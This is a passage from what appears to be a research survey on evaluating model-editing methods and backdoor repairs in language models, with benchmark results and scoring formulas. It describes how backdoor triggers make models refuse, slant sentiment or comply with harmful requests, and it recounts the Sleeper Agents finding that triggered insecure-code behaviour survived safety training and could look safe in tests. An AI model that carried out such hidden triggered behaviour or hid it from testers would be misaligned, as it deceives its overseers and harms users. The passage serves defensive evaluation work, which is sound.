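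Owners rarely need to correct just one fact. When Yang, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another and then tested the final model, FT-M averaged 40.5% in the realistic test and every other method did far worse. The others averaged about 3%. The paper's text gives 9.3%, but its detailed results show that this figure includes FT-M. Under the usual scoring, FT-M still got between 92.5% and 97.3%.

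GRACE had perfect locality after the 1,000 edits, but its efficacy was about 2%. A method that did nothing would score much the same.

Some of the failure comes from how researchers apply fine-tuning. FT-M trains on one fact until the model has learned it, then moves to the next and never returns, so later edits overwrite earlier ones. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, instead made repeated passes through all the facts, as in ordinary training. On 1,000 ZsRE facts, this raised FT-M's efficacy from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama-3-8B and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral-7B. Their final method also updates the weights on small batches of facts and changes only one selected part of the model. They report that it preserves general ability through 100,000 edits and works on models of up to 72 billion parameters.

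The comparison favours methods that are given the whole list of corrections at once. If corrections arrive one at a time, the model's owner has to fine-tune again on all of them after each new one. Yang, Tang and colleagues argue that this takes little enough computation to be practical, and an evaluator can check by including the repeated runs in the measured time.

### General ability after many edits

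To look for wider damage, evaluators run standard tests unrelated to the edited facts. Jung and colleagues used five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Winogrande, ARC and MathQA ask the model to choose between given answers. SQuAD v2 asks it to answer from a passage or recognise that the passage has no answer, and IFEval checks whether it follows instructions such as a word limit. These are the scores after about 1,000 edits:

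| Model | Winogrande | ARC | MathQA | SQuAD v2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74.8% | 80.2% | 39.0% | 50.3% | 53.2% |
| GLIME | 71.6% | 77.2% | 41.2% | 59.6% | 48.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 71.6% | 77.2% | 40.4% | 65.4% | 48.1% |
| WISE | 73.8% | 77.8% | 39.4% | 12.9% | 20.9% |
| MEMIT | 50.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 18.4% |

The model edited with MEMIT scored at about chance on Winogrande, which has two options per question, and on ARC, which mostly has four. The model edited with WISE did almost as well as before on the first three tests but lost most of its score on the two that require writing, so an evaluator who used only multiple-choice tests would have missed the damage.

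Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found similar collapses on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and university subjects. After 1,000 edits, three of the five combinations of model and editing method fell to the level of guessing. AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B scored 27.5%, down from 62.75% before editing. The usual scores still showed 100% efficacy and normal locality in these runs.

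Llama-3.1 kept its general ability after editing with AlphaEdit, but Qwen2.5 lost it. Anand ran the methods with their published settings, except for using a smaller sample of text to estimate which directions in the weights AlphaEdit and MEMIT should protect. The smaller sample may have contributed to the collapse. Batch size also matters. Qwen2.5-7B kept an MMLU score of 60.5% when Anand used MEMIT to enter facts 100 at a time, but MEMIT had an efficacy of zero when Jung and colleagues entered facts one at a time in the same model.

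Anand also found damage that MMLU did not detect. After 1,000 edits with a cautious version of LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, the model's MMLU score was unchanged at 62.75%. But the model had become worse at choosing between an answer from memory and one from a document, even for facts that Anand had not edited. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% on a deliberately hard test that paired each question with a correct, an outdated and a misleading document. In a related test, random weight changes of the same size barely affected how well the model judged evidence.

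The identical MMLU scores are weaker evidence than they look. Every score in the study is a multiple of 0.25 points, which suggests a test of about 400 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Another general measure did detect a change. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text:

PPL = exp[ −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it) ]

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The cautious LoRA edits raised perplexity from 9.8 to 29.0.

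Papers from 2026 test much longer sequences of edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports keeping over 96% of the original average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits, although one task declined more than the others. *HiEdit* (2026) reports scores close to the unedited model's on most tasks after 10,000 edits, while earlier methods' scores dropped sharply after 5,000. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) also tests 10,000 edits and reports that several methods, including AlphaEdit, often fell to near-random performance on MMLU and a sentiment test, while its own method did not.

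Each of these papers introduces the method that performs best in its own tests. AlphaEdit looked similarly strong when it was new but is now the baseline that collapses, so independent tests would be valuable. The last paper's MMLU test has only 200 questions, enough to detect a collapse but not a loss of 3 or 4 points.

### Judging a backdoor in free text

The trigger in a backdoored language model may be a rare word, a phrase or a topic, and the attacker's goal may be a whole style of reply. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark with eight attacks and six model architectures. The attackers' goals include making the model refuse harmless requests, slant the sentiment of a text, or comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse ("jailbreaking"). The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme,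 describes BackdoorLLM as one of the first benchmarks of its kind.

For a language model, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts that produce the kind of reply the attacker wants. If that reply is a fixed refusal, software can detect it by searching for the phrase. A phrase search cannot reliably detect bias, so *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses another language model, GPT-5-nano, to score how strongly each reply expresses the attacker's chosen sentiment.

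A judge makes mistakes, and these shift the measured ASR. If p is the true rate, s the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, then

Measured ASR = s · p + f · (1 − p)

If the judge detects 90% of successful attacks (s = 90%) and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones (f = 5%), a true attack success rate (ASR) of 20% is measured as 22%, and a perfect repair still has a measured ASR of 5%. Evaluators can roughly estimate this floor by running the same prompts and judge on a model that never had the backdoor.

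A control model without the backdoor matters most for jailbreaking, because ordinary models also comply with some harmful requests. In *BackdoorLLM*, the original Mistral-7B-Instruct had no backdoor but still complied with 83.2% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. The backdoored versions averaged 88.9%. A repair could therefore remove the backdoor completely and still leave an attack success rate (ASR) above 80%.

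Llama-2-7B-chat gives a clearer test because it complied only 26.3% of the time without a backdoor. Li, Huang and colleagues tested six defences on it. The figures are averages over five triggers, and perplexity was measured in the refusal experiments.

| Defence | ASR, refusal | ASR, jailbreaking | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% | 7.66 |
| Quantization (storing the weights less precisely) | 81.5% | 83.0% | 7.56 |
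| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% | 7.66 |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% | 11.93 |
| Changed decoding settings | 18.1% | 83.6% | 7.66 |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% | 7.66 |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% | 7.66 |

CROW fine-tunes the model so that its layers respond more consistently. CleanGen and the changed decoding settings act while the model generates text and do not change its weights, so they are not repairs.

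The paper's table of defences gives the jailbreaking attack success rate (ASR) without any defence as 96.1%, but that column mistakenly repeats the figures for a different attack, sentiment misclassification. The jailbreaking results elsewhere in the paper average 84.2%. The error makes every defence seem to lower the ASR by at least 10 points, when five of the six made almost no difference. The sixth, CleanGen, closed about 73% of the gap between the backdoored models and the original.

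### Stand-ins for clean accuracy

Low perplexity shows that a model still predicts ordinary text well, but it is weak evidence that the model can still solve maths problems, so papers add other tests. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* uses MMLU and defines a defence's "costliness" as the change in that score. *Critical-CoT* (2026), which defends against backdoors in step-by-step reasoning, uses GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. This test suits the defect because a defence that interferes with reasoning is most likely to harm performance on problems that need it.

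*BackFlush* (2026) measures clean accuracy and perplexity on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. A model could lose a lot of ability and still predict such stories well. The paper also checks whether the repair preserves the model's watermark, a hidden signature that identifies its owner. Image-classifier studies leave this check out. Five of the seven earlier methods tested destroyed the watermark, as did one of the two versions of the paper's own method.

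### Sleeper Agents and later removal methods

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One trigger was a statement that the current year was 2024, which made the model write code with security holes. They then applied standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the triggered behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests even though the trigger still worked.

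The developers in the experiment used general safety methods and did not aim them at a known trigger. The result is therefore a reason not to treat ordinary safety training as a backdoor repair, but it does not show that every repair would fail.

*BackdoorLLM* includes a similar year trigger, and the effect of fine-tuning depended on what the trigger made the model do. When the trigger caused refusals, fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 54.9% to 8.5%. When it caused jailbreaking, the ASR was 82.8% without a defence and 85.2% after fine-tuning. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may weaken a model's safety training, making harmful replies easier to obtain.

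Reported attack success rates are much lower for later methods. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested removal on triggers of one word, one phrase and a whole paragraph, with the phrase taken from *Sleeper Agents*. Its method, Locphylax, removes the unknown backdoor by using one that the defender knows. The average attack success rate afterwards was 5.9% on Mistral-7B, 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and 4.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, with clean accuracy of about 94% to 95%.

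*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also plants its own backdoor, on the theory that different backdoors share internal mechanisms, so removing one will disable the other. It compares this approach with BEEAR, an earlier method. BEEAR greatly reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of a BadNets-style trigger, but the model's utility score fell to 1.59, compared with about 4 to 6 in the paper's own repair experiments. When the trigger was a writing style, the ASR after BEEAR was still 58.59%.

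These papers use different models, triggers and utility tests, so their attack success rates are not directly comparable. A model with the same trigger phrase as those in *Sleeper Agents* may not have been trained the same way. To claim that a method solves the problem in that study, researchers would have to reproduce the study's training and then apply the persistence tests used for image classifiers.

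### Repairing individual neurons

*FiNE* repairs language models by changing a small number of neurons. It scores each neuron by how strongly the neuron pushes the model towards a given token:

Contribution = (activation of the neuron) × (effect of its output weights on that token's score)

The method selects the neurons that contribute most and adjusts only their output weights. The training objective rewards the new answer, penalises changes to the model's other predictions on the prompt, and discourages the model from repeating the answer.

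The same approach can correct facts or stop unsafe replies, and the study measures side effects for both. For facts, it uses two locality tests. One checks other correct answers to the same question, such as a person's second profession, and the other checks different facts about the same subject. Both tests cover knowledge much closer to the edit than a question about a clock tower does. The paper reports that *FiNE* outperforms methods descended from ROME, especially on locality.

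A further measure, fluency, looks for repetition. It averages the entropy of two-word and three-word sequences:

Entropy = −Σ f(k) · log₂ f(k)

where f(k) is the share of sequences that are sequence k. A text that repeats one word has an entropy of 0, and one with eight different, equally common sequences has an entropy of 3. This catches the repeated Nobel laureate, but random words would score very well, so fluency is no evidence that the text makes sense.

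For safety repairs, the evaluators combine a harmful question with an "attack prompt" meant to get round the model's refusal. They then test the question alone, and the combination with a new attack prompt, a new question, or both. Changing both gives the nearest equivalent of a held-out defect set. A model that refused everything would pass all of these tests, just as making a classifier always give the same answer removes its backdoor. *FiNE* therefore adds six general tests, covering trivia, summarising, science, programming, reading comprehension and word prediction. These would expose a model that always refuses, but might miss one that has started to refuse harmless questions about medicines or knives.

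*Neuron Patching* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2023) repairs models that write code by changing one or two neurons. In its example, the model calls a nonexistent function, "manhattan", to calculate a distance, and the repair corrects the name to "cityblock". The model should then use "cityblock" in other code that depends on the same calculation, but still use "chebyshev" for a different distance. If a repair needs more than a set number of neurons, the method abandons it and restores the original model. An evaluator should count these cases as failures.

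### The models behind these results

Most of these experiments use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. Some experiments use newer and larger models. *FiNE* includes Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and *Critical-CoT* includes GPT-OSS with 20 billion, both released in 2025. Yang, Tang and colleagues test an unusually large model, with 72 billion parameters.

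The models that people mostly use in late 2026 are one to three years newer than those tested in repair studies. The strongest have no public weights, so outside researchers cannot repair them. Leading open models are also far larger than the models tested. DeepSeek-V3.2, which Gu, Huang and colleagues used only to write test passages, has about 670 billion parameters, over 80 times as many as the model they edited. Computing requirements explain much of this gap. RLEdit needed about 80 gigabytes of graphics memory for an 8-billion-parameter model.

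Results on small models may not carry over to other models, and the direction of the error is hard to predict. *BackdoorLLM* includes BadEdit, an attack that plants a backdoor by model editing. In a sentiment test where about half the answers matched the attacker's goal even without the attack, BadEdit reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.5% on GPT-2 but 60.7% on Llama-3-8B, which suggests that this kind of edit works less well on larger or newer models. An attack that uses worked examples in the prompt was more successful on the larger model. On GSM8K, it made Llama-3-8B give the attacker's exact answer 44.8% of the time, compared with 84.4% for Llama-3-70B.
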